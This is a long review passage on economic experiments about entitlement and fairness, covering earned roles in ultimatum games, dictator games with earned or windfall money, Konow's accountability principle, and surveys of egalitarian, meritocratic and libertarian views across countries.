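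Those three responders each gave up $10 to stop a seller who had won a quiz from keeping $90. The four proposers who offered $10 made $22.50 on average, less than half of what an equal split would have brought them. Earning the role was not enough to make a tenth of the money acceptable to most of these responders. However, four offers are too few to estimate a rejection rate, and without equally low offers from proposers who had won nothing, we cannot tell whether the contest made responders any more lenient.

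Smith takes the low number of rejections as a sign that proposers predict well what responders will accept. But proposers who avoid unacceptable offers leave little evidence of the lowest offer responders would accept. Experimenters can solve this problem by asking every responder in advance what she would accept, as Kahneman and colleagues did.

### The replication that failed

*Entitled Women* (Demiral and Mollerstrom, 2017) used this method with 128 students at George Mason University. Participants spent five minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers, earning 25 cents per correct answer. Then they played one ultimatum game for $20. In half the sessions the better performer in each pair became the proposer, and in the other half the computer chose the proposer at random.

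At first the original result seemed to hold. Proposers offered $8.29 on average when they got the role by chance and $7.36 when they earned it. The difference was borderline significant in one test (p = 0.050) and not significant in another that adjusted for arithmetic scores and attitudes to risk (p = 0.155). Almost the whole drop came from women, whose average offer fell from $8.44 to $6.57, while men's fell from $8.13 to $7.95. Demiral and Mollerstrom proposed that strengthening feelings of entitlement might help to close the gender gap in negotiation, but splitting the 64 proposers by sex and treatment leaves only about sixteen in each group.

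Responders did not demand less when the proposer had earned the role. The smallest offer they would accept averaged $5.03, compared with $4.77 when the proposer had the role by chance (p = 0.72). Proposers had expected this minimum to fall from $5.29 to $4.79, but that difference was not significant either. People did seem to consider how the proposer got the role when they were asked what was fair. Asked to judge as a disinterested third party, proposers who had earned the role thought it fair for the proposer to have about $12 of the $20, and responders gave similar answers. Many responders would thus have accepted much less than the $8 or so that they thought fair.

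In *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, Demiral and Mollerstrom (2018) reported three experiments, two in the laboratory and one online, and could not reproduce the main 2017 finding, the effect of an earned role, in any of them. They issued this paper as a corrected version of the 2017 one, so the earlier figures, including those for responders, deserve only limited trust. In the journal article, Demiral and Mollerstrom (2020) give the total as 1,254 participants and add that the effect was also absent in the pooled data.

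A rough calculation shows how much more sensitive the larger study was. If half the participants were proposers, split equally between the treatments, and offers had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the difference between the two average offers would have a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 3.5 points for two groups of 24. The 7.5-point drop in the original "divide $10" games is about twice that 3.5-point standard error, so chance could have produced much of it. A true drop of that size would almost certainly have shown up in the pooled data.

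The procedures differed in ways that could still matter. Demiral and Mollerstrom gave everyone the arithmetic task, whereas in the 1991 original only the contest group took the quiz. The 1991 comparison therefore mixed the effect of winning the role with the effect of taking a paid quiz. If some of the original effect came from the quiz itself, a design that gives both groups the same task would remove it. The 2017 answers offer some support for this explanation. Proposers whom the computer had picked at random rated how much they deserved the role at more than 7 out of 10, against about 9 for those who had earned it, apparently because they too had done five minutes of sums.

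The margin of victory was also narrower than in the original, where the best of twelve faced the seventh. Demiral and Mollerstrom paired the best performer with the second best, the third with the fourth and so on, to keep the proposers in the two treatments alike. Those who earned the role had solved 7.97 problems on average and their partners 7.24. But their participants did not learn how others had scored, so a proposer knew only that she had done better than her partner, and it is hard to see why a narrower margin she did not know about would make her more generous.

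The wording of the instructions may better explain the failed replications. Demiral and Mollerstrom told participants that performance had decided the roles and that the proposer's position was more advantageous, but they describe no announcement that the winners had "earned the right" to it. Hoffman and Spitzer's results suggest that such words matter. Hoffman and colleagues specified in their working paper's abstract that the instructions reinforced the right as earned, but they left that condition out of the published abstract, where a high quiz score appears to be enough. If it is the announcement that lowers offers, the effect comes largely from the experimenter's authority, and replications without the announcement should be expected to fail.

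Making proposers pay for their role could give them a firmer claim. Güth, who had helped introduce the ultimatum game, and Tietz took up this idea in a 1986 study of auctioned bargaining positions. If losing bidders get nothing, the bids also indicate how much people expect to have to offer. Someone who thinks responders will accept a token offer should pay almost the full stake for the role, while someone who expects to give up 40 percent should pay at most 60 percent. But an auction tends to select people who plan to keep the most or are most optimistic about what responders will accept. A low offer from a winning bidder may reflect this selection, so it is weak evidence that paying for a position makes people feel entitled to exploit it. This problem is smaller when a quiz on current events determines who proposes.

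For ultimatum offers, the replication with 1,254 participants should count for more than the original experiments, which had groups of two dozen pairs. An earned role by itself probably changes offers very little, and the larger drop in the early experiments may have depended on an announcement, a sales setting or chance. The replication tested only ultimatum games, so it doesn't bear on the lower offers of dictators who had won the quiz. Its failure to reproduce the drop also doesn't count against the proportional proposals in *The origin of wealth matters*, where players had earned the money as well as the right to propose. No experiment here gives good evidence that responders will accept less from someone who has won the role, and the only direct measure of their minimum demands, which may not mean much, rose by 26 cents.

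## Dictator games: who earned the money

The winners of Hoffman and colleagues' quiz earned the role of dictator, but the ten dollars they divided still came from the experimenters. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren had dictators earn the money itself. In other experiments, the recipient earned the money and a dictator who had done no work divided it.

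### Dictators who earned the stake

Cherry and colleagues gave their dictators a 17-question exam, as Oxoby and Spraggon report in *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (2004). The result determined whether a dictator had $10 or $40 to divide with an anonymous recipient who had earned none of it. In the comparison group, the experimenters supplied the money.

Carlsson, He and Martinsson (2012) report in *Easy come, easy go* that 15 to 20 percent of dictators with a windfall gave nothing, compared with 70 to 79 percent of those who had earned the money. When Cherry and colleagues ran the earned version with a double-blind procedure, 92 percent of dictators with $10 and 97 percent of those with $40 gave nothing, and nobody gave more than a fifth of the sum.

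The quiz experiments left open whether earning the money matters to dictators who have nobody to impress. These figures suggest that it does. More than nine in ten of Cherry and colleagues' double-blind dictators, who had earned their money, gave nothing, compared with two-thirds of Hoffman and colleagues', who had a windfall. However, these were separate experiments with different participants.

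The result is weak evidence of respect for work, because a greedy dictator would also keep her earnings. The dictators may also have kept the money simply because it was not a windfall. Psychologists have suggested that people keep separate mental accounts for earned money and windfalls and spend windfalls more freely. On that view, dictators in ordinary games give money away because they got it for free, and Cherry and colleagues' dictators treated their earnings as people usually treat their own money.

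This objection is a good reason not to take the usual gift as a measure of how generous people are with their wages. But it also implies that a dictator would give away about the same share of money somebody else earned as of money from the experimenter, since both are free to her.

### When the receiver did the work

Oxoby and Spraggon tested this with 168 pairs of students in Canada, keeping partners in separate rooms. In one treatment, the receivers had 45 minutes to answer 20 questions from admissions tests for graduate and business schools. Up to eight correct answers earned $10, nine to 14 earned $20, and 15 or more earned $40. The dictators arrived later and had up to ten minutes to look through a copy of the exam. Each dictator then opened an envelope containing a receipt for the amount their partner had earned, and wrote on it how much the partner would get.

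In another treatment, the dictators took the exam themselves. In the baseline nobody did, and dictators received $10, $20 or $40 at random. The average gifts, as a share of the sum, were as follows:

| Sum | Nobody earned it | Dictator earned it | Receiver earned it | Gave more than half when the receiver earned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 23.5% | no cases | 27.5% | 2 of 16 |
| $20 | 20.2% | 0% | 46.0% | 11 of 35 |
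| $40 | 20.0% | 0% | 63.8% | 20 of 32 |

No dictator in the baseline gave more than half. When the receiver had earned $40, the most common gift was 75 percent, and some dictators handed back everything. (The paper also gives an overall figure of 42 percent for gifts above half, which would be 35 of 83 dictators and not the 33 in the table, so the count for $40 may be two too low.)

None of the dictators who had earned the money gave anything. Judging by the sizes of the other groups, there were only 24 of them, so the true share of givers among such dictators could be as high as about 12 percent.

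The natural explanation for these results is that many dictators thought the money belonged, at least in part, to the person who had taken the exam. If earning only gave dictators an excuse to keep money, it would matter only when they had earned it themselves. A dictator who wanted to keep money her partner had earned would lack that excuse, but she could keep it anyway, since nobody can overrule her. A norm of equal division doesn't explain the results either, because an equal split would mean giving 50 percent, not 75. The free-money objection can't explain the difference between the baseline and the receiver-earned treatment, because the dictators had done nothing for the money in either.

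The $10 row supports this reading. A receiver could produce $10 by leaving the exam blank, so that amount was no evidence of work, and dictators gave about the same share as in the baseline (p = 0.88). Larger sums showed that the receiver had answered more questions correctly, and dictators gave a larger share of them. In the baseline, the share did not rise with the sum, so the size of the stake alone cannot explain the pattern.

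Receivers who produced $40 got about $25.50 on average, and those who produced $10 got $2.75, so a receiver who produced $30 more got roughly $23 more. The dictators only partly respected the receivers' claim to what they had produced, and they took about twice as many dollars from the receivers who had produced the most as from those who had produced the least.

Oxoby and Spraggon avoided the word "earned" in their instructions, which told dictators that the other person had "generated" the money. Hoffman and Spitzer's contest seems to have had much less effect when the experimenter didn't announce that the winner had earned the right. Oxoby and Spraggon's dictators had more direct evidence of work, since they could see how hard the questions were. But giving them a copy of the exam before they divided the money also hinted that the exam mattered.

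Bradley Ruffle had found a smaller effect of the same kind in *More Is Better, but Fair Is Fair* (1998). Receivers who scored in the top half on a general knowledge quiz produced $10 for the dictator to divide, and those in the bottom half produced $4. Dictators gave 45 percent on average to the high scorers and 23 percent to the low scorers, compared with 34 percent when chance had determined the sum. A low score therefore reduced a receiver's share by about as many percentage points as a high score raised it. Oxoby and Spraggon found no such penalty at $10. They attribute their larger gifts partly to the higher stakes and partly to their scoring. Ruffle's dictators knew only that a receiver had done better or worse than others, whereas a receipt for $40 in Oxoby and Spraggon's experiment meant at least 15 correct answers.

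### Merit, luck and seniority

An exam gives everyone the same opportunity and also ranks people by merit. Either could make a dictator feel entitled to her advantage. Schurter and Wilson (2009), in *Justice and Fairness in the Dictator Game*, call the equal opportunity "fairness" and the reward of merit "justice". Their example is the qualifying laps of a NASCAR race, where the fastest driver earns the best starting position. The other drivers might accept this because everyone had the same chance, or because the fastest driver deserves it.

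To separate the two, they assigned the dictator's role in four ways among students at George Mason University. A quiz about the university combined equal opportunity with merit. A die roll gave both players an equal chance without ranking them. Ranking students by seniority, measured in credit hours completed or in progress, established some merit but did not give everyone the same opportunity. In the fourth treatment, the computer chose at random, and the instructions did not explain how. The experimenters provided the $16 in every treatment, so the dictators could have earned their role but not the money.

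Dictators gave 35 percent on average when they did not know how they had got the role, 34 percent after the die roll, 24 percent after the quiz and 18 percent when the role was assigned by seniority. Schurter and Wilson conclude that justice, but not fairness, legitimises the dictator's right to the money. Each group had only 20 to 22 dictators, and the seniority result is firmer than the quiz result. The quiz lowered gifts significantly in one-tailed tests (p = 0.037 against the unexplained assignment and 0.047 against the die), but a test comparing whole distributions detected no difference.

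Dictators chosen by an open die roll were no more generous than dictators assigned the role without explanation, which counts against Hoffman and colleagues' suspicion that a lottery puts people in a sharing mood. The suspicion could still be right, because Schurter and Wilson think students who heard no explanation may have assumed a lottery, since they expect experimenters to be impartial.

Schurter and Wilson chose seniority, measured in credit hours, because American universities give older students the first pick of housing, courses and parking. Completing more coursework doesn't make a student more deserving of $16, so the dictators may have felt entitled to the money under a familiar custom rather than felt that they deserved it. If so, custom supported keeping the money at least as well as a contest did.

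A custom may satisfy only the person it favours. One graduate student got into the seniority sessions by accident and reported only graduate credits, which are far fewer than an undergraduate can collect. An undergraduate therefore became the dictator and gave nothing to the graduate student, who complained to the experimenters.

Another objection to contests for the dictator's role is that only the better half of the participants become dictators, and people who do well in quizzes may be more competitive or less generous to begin with. Random assignment draws dictators from both halves, so some of the gap between the groups could come from differences between the people rather than from earning the role. Schurter and Wilson found no sign of this among their quiz winners. Dictators with higher scores gave slightly more, though the relationship was not significant (a rank correlation of 0.31).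 This check is weak because it covers only 22 people, all from the top half.

The objection has less force where the participants earn money. In Oxoby and Spraggon's experiment, every student in the dictators' room became a dictator whatever her score, so the exam removed nobody. When the receivers took the exam, the dictators took none, and the experimenters matched them with receivers at random. A difference in character between good and bad test-takers therefore cannot explain why these dictators gave more when the receiver had earned $40 than when the receiver had earned $10.

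### Windfalls in the laboratory and at the supermarket

Carlsson and colleagues removed the role of performance by paying everyone who did the task the same amount. In October 2008 they recruited students leaving a supermarket on Renmin University's campus in Beijing. In the laboratory sessions, they randomly assigned those who turned up to one of two groups. They gave one group 50 yuan, about $7. The other group earned the same amount by answering a 20-minute survey about plastic bags and the supermarket, and nobody refused to take part. Everyone could then donate some of the money to a Chinese poverty-relief charity, in a private booth and under a double-blind procedure.

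The field sessions took place at the supermarket, where the experimenters wore its uniform. They presented the windfall as part of a "Thank you Customer" campaign and the survey as the supermarket's own, so the students did not know they were in an experiment.

In the laboratory, students donated an average of 74 percent of a windfall and 29 percent of money they had earned. At the supermarket, customers donated 37 percent and 19 percent. Earning the money thus reduced donations in both settings, although the supermarket comparison is a little less secure. Customers learned about the survey before they agreed to take part, so those willing to give up 20 minutes for 50 yuan may have differed from those willing to accept 50 yuan for nothing.

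Most of the difference in the laboratory came from students who gave everything away. Of those with a windfall, 61 percent did so, compared with 7 percent of those who had answered the survey. Among students who gave only some of the money, earning it made no significant difference. If a researcher hands students cash and then asks them to donate it, they may conclude that the money was meant for the charity all along, but answering questions for twenty minutes gives them a reason to regard it as pay.

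The amounts are also high because a large earthquake had struck Sichuan that May. Individual donations to charity in China in 2008 were 13 times their 2007 level. The earthquake would have raised donations in all four groups, however, so it does not explain why earning lowered them.

The free-money objection is therefore largely right about what dictators give from money they have earned. People give away much less of a sum they have worked for, even if the work was only a survey, so the usual gift from a windfall overstates what they would give from earnings. But the objection does not account for earned claims in general, because it cannot explain why dictators give up more of a sum when the other person has worked for it.

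### When dictators can take

A dictator who returned $30 of $40 may instead have been repaying the receiver's trust, which is how Oxoby and Spraggon interpret the gifts. Their receivers knew before the exam that a stranger would decide how much of the money they kept, but they trusted that stranger enough to work hard anyway, and about two-thirds answered at least 11 questions correctly. Faillo and colleagues regard this possible repayment of trust as a flaw in the design for anyone who wants to measure respect for property.

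In their own experiment with lottery scratchcards, at LUISS University in Rome, they therefore handed out the dictator game instructions only after participants had finished the slider task. Both players started with five cards worth a euro each. A coin toss decided who would be the dictator. The dictator then received her partner's envelope and could take cards out or put some of her own in. She replaced any card she moved with a piece of cardboard, so that nobody could tell from the envelope what she had done.

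In Faillo and colleagues' experiment, dictators took about 3.0 of their partner's five cards when the partner had brought them from home and about 2.4 when the partner had earned them, averaged over the two show-up fees. They therefore left partners who had worked about 60 cents more, out of five euros. The difference in the number of cards was significant only among participants who received the lower fee. Seven of 58 dictators took nothing, on balance, from partners with cards from home, compared with 10 of 55 when the partners had worked.

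Dictators showed little respect for earned property here, even though the case for respecting it was unusually strong. The dictator had done the same task as her partner and had already earned five cards for it. Splitting the cards equally or in proportion to work would have left each player with five, but on average dictators ended up with about 7.4 and partners with 2.6. Partners had expected to lose about as many cards as they did. Dictators who thought their partners expected them to take a lot also took more (a correlation of 0.50), though some may have formed that belief to excuse what they wanted to do.

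John List (2007) and Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2013) also let dictators take money that the other player had earned. According to Faillo and colleagues, participants in those experiments took almost nothing. Strict anonymity is a plausible reason for the difference, since people may leave a worker's money alone mainly when somebody might see them take it. The results in Rome suggest that private respect for work is much weaker than the gifts in Oxoby and Spraggon's table would imply, though they do not rule it out.

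### Pooled estimates

Most of these experiments had only a few dozen dictators in each group, so studies that combine many of them are useful. The best-known is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study of dictator games. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) reports that 64 percent of dictators in the meta-study gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 percent. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and found the results robust with one important exception. Engel had found no significant effect of letting dictators also take money, but the reanalysis found a substantial one.

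Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022), in *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, pooled laboratory dictator games and found that dictators gave more when their endowment was unearned and when the recipient was a charity. The first finding agrees in direction with the results from Cherry and colleagues and from Beijing, where dictators gave less when they had earned the money.

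Flage pooled games in which the receiver starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. The data cover 39 experiments and 7,262 decisions, including decisions from ordinary dictator games used for comparison. Receivers ended up with 35.5 percent of the money in the taking games and 27.5 percent in the giving games, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, although the possible final divisions were the same. Dictators also took less when the receiver had earned the money, in line with Engel's earlier results.

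The gap between taking and giving was about 0.57 standard deviations larger when participants had earned the money. If 0.26 standard deviations correspond to 8 percentage points, then 0.57 correspond to roughly 17 or 18, which would be a large effect. In the experiments with earned money, the dictator had earned it in the giving game and the receiver in the taking game. The gap therefore widens both when dictators keep more of their own earnings and when they take less of the receiver's, and the estimate does not separate the two.

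The estimate also rests on only nine of the 54 comparisons between the two games, and Flage did not preregister the analysis. The results varied a good deal between experiments, and about 70 percent of that variation reflects real differences in effect rather than sampling error. The pool also includes the published version of Oxoby and Spraggon's experiment, in which dictators kept everything they had earned and returned much of what others had earned, so the estimate is partly a restatement of that result.

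## Dividing what two people produced: effort, talent and luck

In most of the dictator games with earned money, only one person in each pair produced the sum. When both produced it, each has a claim, and whoever divides the money has to compare their claims. Suppose two people fold letters for a few minutes, and the first earns $7 and the second $3. The first may have folded more letters, or she may have folded the same number at a higher rate of pay. A split in proportion to earnings gives her 70 percent either way. Many people would give her 70 percent only if she had folded more letters, because she had no influence over the rate.

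### The accountability principle

The economist James Konow calls this idea the accountability principle. As Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, states it, a person's fair share varies in proportion to the relevant things she can influence, such as how hard she works. It does not depend on things she cannot reasonably influence, such as a physical handicap. If two people put in x₁ and x₂ and together earn Y, the first person's fair share is

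x₁Y/(x₁ + x₂).

Konow tested the principle at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, where pairs of students stuffed fund-raising letters into envelopes. In one treatment every letter earned 50 cents, and the students did as many as they could in five minutes. A student who finished 12 letters while her partner finished eight would be entitled to $6 of their $10. In the other treatment everyone finished ten letters, but the experimenter set different rates within each pair, between 25 and 75 cents a letter. A student could produce $7 and her partner $3, but under the principle each should still get $5.

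Konow also had spectators divide some of the money, paying each a fixed fee so that they had no stake in the result. When every letter earned the same, a worker who had done ten percentage points more of the letters received about nine points more of the money. This is better evidence that spectators rewarded work than the averages are. Spectators gave the first worker an average of 49.4 percent of the money for 49.1 percent of the letters, but splitting everything evenly would have come almost as close. When the workers did equal work at different rates per letter, 21 of 24 spectators split the money exactly in half.

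How closely the spectators followed the principle depended on the form they filled in. The first version listed how many letters each worker had finished and how much each had earned, and 46 percent of spectators chose the exactly proportional split. A second version listed each worker's letters but only the pair's total earnings, and the figure rose to 79 percent. Konow suspects that some spectators avoided copying out the amounts on the first form because people dislike doing the obvious. The second form may also have steered spectators, since the workers differed on it only in their letters. In the treatment with unequal rates, spectators read in the instructions that the difference in rates was arbitrary. The spectators therefore applied the principle very consistently after the experimenter had separated the relevant differences from the irrelevant ones.

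### What a stake does to the judgment

Other students divided money that they and a partner had earned by finishing letters. When every letter earned the same, the dictators had finished 51.6 percent of the letters on average and took 64.4 percent of the money. When both partners had finished ten letters and the dictator always had the higher rate of pay, the dictators took 59.2 percent. The higher rate gave these dictators an excuse for taking more, but they exceeded their fair share by no more than dictators without that excuse.

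Plain greed could explain both figures. Konow wanted to know whether dictators also persuaded themselves that a larger share was fair. In his model, a dictator chooses the amount y that she takes and the amount φ that she believes to be fair, so as to maximise

v(y) − f(y − φ) − c(φ − η).

Here η is the share the dictator would think fair if she had no stake, and v is the value she puts on the money. The second term, f, is her discomfort at taking more than she believes is fair. The third, c, is the utility she loses by convincing herself that a share other than η is fair. A dictator who easily deceives herself raises φ, the share she believes is fair, and takes more without discomfort. One who cannot must take less or put up with the discomfort. A spectator has no v term, so she allocates η.

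To measure φ, Konow gave 36 of the dictators with the higher rate an unexpected second decision. They divided the earnings of two strangers, one paid at the dictator's own rate and the other at her partner's. Although they could no longer gain anything, they gave the stranger paid at their own rate 55.8 percent on average, while spectators who had never had a stake gave 50.8 percent. The dictators who had departed from an even split in the first round had taken 73.2 percent for themselves, and they now gave that stranger 59.1 percent. About two-fifths of the excess over half therefore remained when the money was no longer theirs. Konow estimates that a larger part, 57 percent, was due to self-deception, because he averages the individual ratios and includes only dictators whose choices fitted the model. Only 17 of those dictators had been unfair, and 12 of the 17 showed some self-deception.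 One wrote afterwards, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

The dictators may also have wanted to look consistent. The experimenter knew who they were, and someone who had just taken 70 percent because of a higher rate might feel foolish splitting the next pair's money evenly. About half of the unfair dictators repeated their first division and half moved towards equality, so their choices don't show whether this was the reason. The measure may also miss some self-deception, because almost a quarter of the unfair dictators doubted that their partners existed and could take everything without thinking it fair to a real person. At the least, having had a stake changed what people were later willing to treat as fair. This self-serving bias does more harm when two people who both have it must agree.

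### Three ideals of a fair share

Konow examined how far one principle could explain people's judgments. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), four economists in Norway, studied how many people hold each of several principles. They used participants with money at stake, because a spectator gives up nothing by stating an opinion. They recruited 96 first-year students at a business school in Bergen and gave each 300 kroner, about $50, and a randomly assigned rate of return. The low rate doubled any money a student invested, and the high rate quadrupled it.

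The students then decided how much to invest in each of two games with different partners. They could put 0, 100 or 200 kroner into a game and keep whatever they did not invest. Both members of each pair then saw the two investments and the two rates, and each proposed a division of everything the pair had produced. To determine each student's payment, the experimenters picked one of her games at random and then one of the two proposals in it. Each student therefore had good reason to propose the division she wanted.

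If a person invests q at a rate of return a, she produces aq. Suppose A invests 200 kroner at a return of 4, and B invests 100 at a return of 2. A produces 800 kroner and B 200, so they have X = 1,000 to divide. Cappelen and colleagues considered three ideals:

| Ideal | A's fair share | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | X/2 | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | X × q_A/(q_A + q_B) | 667 | 333 |
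| Libertarian | a_A × q_A | 800 | 200 |

A strict egalitarian divides the total equally, regardless of investments and returns. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, and so divides the total in proportion to their investments, which is Konow's accountability principle. A libertarian, in the sense that goes back to Nozick, lets each person keep what she has produced, even if her rate of return was due to luck.

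These three views do not always fall in this order. If A invests only 100 at her return of 4 and B invests 200 at a return of 2, each produces 400. Strict egalitarians and libertarians then both split the 800 kroner evenly, while liberal egalitarians give A 267.

People with money at stake rarely propose exactly what they think is fair. Cappelen and colleagues assume that person i chooses the amount y for herself that maximises

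γy − βᵢ(y − m)²/(2X),

where m is her fair share under her own ideal, γ is the weight of money and βᵢ is the weight that she gives to fairness. The cost of unfairness grows with the square of the departure from m, so the first few kroner too many hardly trouble her and later ones trouble her more. Setting the derivative to zero gives

y = m + γX/βᵢ.

She takes her fair share plus a fraction γ/βᵢ of the total, up to the whole amount. If βᵢ is zero, she keeps everything.

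A single proposal is not enough to identify both A's ideal and the weight she puts on fairness. Suppose she asks for 767 of the 1,000 kroner. She could be a liberal egalitarian who adds a tenth of the total to her fair share of 667, or a strict egalitarian who cares less about fairness and adds 267 to her fair share of 500. In the second situation, where each side contributes 400 kroner, their requests would differ: the liberal egalitarian would ask for about 347 of the 800 and the strict egalitarian for about 613. The average offer cannot distinguish the ideals, because under each ideal the two partners' fair offers to each other average exactly half. The ideals can be distinguished only by how offers change with investments and returns.

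### What the estimates depend on

The students offered their partners 27 percent on average. They offered nothing in 31 percent of cases and exactly half in 27 percent. From the 190 proposals, Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. The standard errors are nine percentage points for the first two groups and seven for the third, so it is unclear which of the first two is larger. All three ideals are needed to explain the proposals, because the model fits much worse when any one is left out.

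These are estimates of what the students thought was fair, and many did not act on it. About 35 percent gave fairness so little weight that their most common choice was to offer nothing, 30 percent compromised, and 35 percent acted mostly in line with their ideal. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three ideals would have required, so the experimenters could not identify each student's ideal individually. The percentages come from the model, which assumes that everyone holds exactly one of the three ideals in every situation, that the weight on fairness follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, and that each choice includes some random error. The model has no category for a student who thinks a lucky investor should keep part of the gain from a high return, so her choices are counted as one of the three ideals combined with self-interest and error.

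Konow's results cast doubt on the assumption that ideals are stable. Cappelen and colleagues checked whether students switched ideals to suit themselves, for example by adopting the libertarian ideal when they had a high return. By always picking the most profitable ideal, students could have justified an average share of 50 percent where all three ideals agree and 59.3 percent where they differ. Students actually asked for 71 percent and 73 percent, a difference well within chance (p = 0.28). The model also fitted students with high and low returns about equally well. This kind of opportunism was therefore not widespread, although students may not have needed an excuse to take more, since they asked for 71 percent even where the ideals agreed.

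A more serious problem is that students who invested less in one game had usually not invested less overall. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all 300 kroner, with 200 in one game and 100 in the other. When A had invested 200 and B 100 in their joint game, B had usually put her other 200 into a game with someone else, so she had been no lazier or more cautious than A. Yet more than half of the students, the liberal egalitarians and libertarians together, thought that A's larger investment entitled her to more. They may have been respecting A's contribution to this particular pot rather than rewarding her merit.

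### Talent and unequal opportunity

The accountability principle requires distinguishing what people control from what they do not, and talent is hard to classify. The number of letters a student can fold in five minutes depends on dexterity as well as effort. Konow's general theory allows for an adjustment when personal characteristics beyond someone's control have affected her work. His spectators had no information about these characteristics, so they could not adjust for them and treated all of a worker's letters as her own doing.

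In a 2005 working-paper version of their study, Cappelen and colleagues called the rate of return "talent" and the investment "effort". The published version uses the plainer terms "rate of return" and "investment". These are better, because a multiplier that a student receives by chance at the start of a session is a poor stand-in for a lifelong gift for mathematics, and somebody who would ignore the multiplier might well reward the gift.

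Later experiments suggest that many people do reward ability. Jakiela (2014) reports in *How Fair Shares Compare* that work published by Cappelen and various co-authors in 2010 and 2013 found wide support for ideals under which a person's share should reflect her ability as well as her effort. A strict reading of accountability would exclude ability, along with the rate of pay, because no one chooses her abilities. But people seem to discount an externally set price or multiplier while crediting a worker for what she does well. If that is right, they care less about whether a person controls the cause of her success than about whether that cause is part of her.

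Unequal opportunities cause a further difficulty because they change how hard people work. If the student at 75 cents a letter had folded 15 letters, and her partner at 25 cents had become discouraged and stopped at five, the accountability principle would give the first student three-quarters of the money. But with the rates reversed, the partner might have folded 15. Her smaller effort was both a choice and a result of bad luck. This problem did not arise in either experiment, because Konow fixed the work at ten letters whenever the rates differed, and nearly all of the Norwegian students invested the full amount at either rate.

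Some people would equalise initial opportunities and leave the results alone. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, reports that 38.7 percent of respondents, whom it calls "opportunity meritocrats", wanted to redistribute initial opportunities, while 35.2 percent wanted no redistribution and 25.6 percent wanted to redistribute final outcomes. An opportunity meritocrat could accept the 15-to-5 result if both students had received 50 cents a letter, but object to it because they had not. In Schurter and Wilson's experiment, however, an equal chance to win the role of dictator did not by itself make dictators keep more of the money, and most people who would equalise opportunities probably want the better performer to win afterwards.

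### Spectators and strangers' wages

Students at one university provide limited evidence of what people in general think is fair. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, therefore recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway, roughly matching each country's adults by age, gender and region. The spectators divided real wages between pairs of strangers who had done small jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. In each pair, one worker stood to receive $6 and the other nothing, and the spectator could move any whole number of dollars from the first to the second.

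The experimenters randomly assigned spectators to three groups. The first group learned that a lottery had decided which worker got the $6, and the second that the money had gone to the more productive worker. In the third group, a lottery had also decided, but the worker with the $6 lost two dollars for every dollar that the other gained through redistribution. The experimenters measured inequality in the final split with the Gini coefficient, which for two people runs from 0, when both receive the same amount, to 1, when one receives everything.

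When productivity rather than a lottery determined the workers' earnings, the Gini coefficient that spectators chose rose by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. The favoured worker received about 59 cents more of the $6 from Americans and 46 cents more from Norwegians. The share of spectators who split the money equally fell from 53.5 to 15.3 percent among Americans and from 78.4 to 35.6 percent among Norwegians. Most people were willing to undo the result of a lottery even when doing so destroyed money, and this loss had almost no effect on the coefficient, raising it by 0.011 in the United States and 0.049 in Norway.

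The design separates desert from entitlement unusually well. The workers knew from the start that they could earn extra money depending on what they and others did, but the experimenters did not explain how they would assign the earnings until the workers had finished. The more productive worker therefore had not knowingly competed for the $6. Unlike the winners of Hoffman and Spitzer's contest, she had not been told that she had a right to any money, so her performance was the only reason a spectator had to give her more.

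Almås and colleagues used the same choices to estimate how common each view of fairness is. They replaced the liberal egalitarian with the meritocrat, who accepts inequality due to productivity but not luck.

| View | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| None of these | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Each spectator made only one decision, so the estimates compare groups of spectators. The share of egalitarians is the proportion who split equally even when one worker had been more productive. The share of libertarians is the proportion who left all $6 with the lottery winner. The share of meritocrats is the proportion who gave more to the more productive worker minus the proportion who gave more to the lucky one. This subtraction works if nobody rewards luck but not productivity, which seems a safe assumption.

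The libertarian label is less certain. A spectator who leaves $6 with a lottery winner may think the winner owns it, or may think it isn't her place to redistribute strangers' money. Almås and colleagues accept that their definition amounts to finding the existing distribution fair, but argue that this is close to the libertarian position on redistribution. In their data, the two countries differ mainly over luck and equality. The proportion of meritocrats does not differ significantly, although the United States is better known for rewarding merit.

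### The same choice in sixty countries

The researchers then ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, reported in *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026. Worldwide, spectators chose an average Gini coefficient of 0.366 when a lottery had assigned the money, 0.417 when undoing the lottery was costly, and 0.678 when the money had gone to the more productive worker, according to the working paper figures in Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. The countries disagreed mostly about luck. Norwegians chose the least inequality and the Chinese the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, and the libertarian view was most common in China and India. An earlier review of the data, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen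 and colleagues, 2022), found that people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality from luck and less from performance than people inside it. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, cautions that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since some cultures see a meaning in everything that happens.

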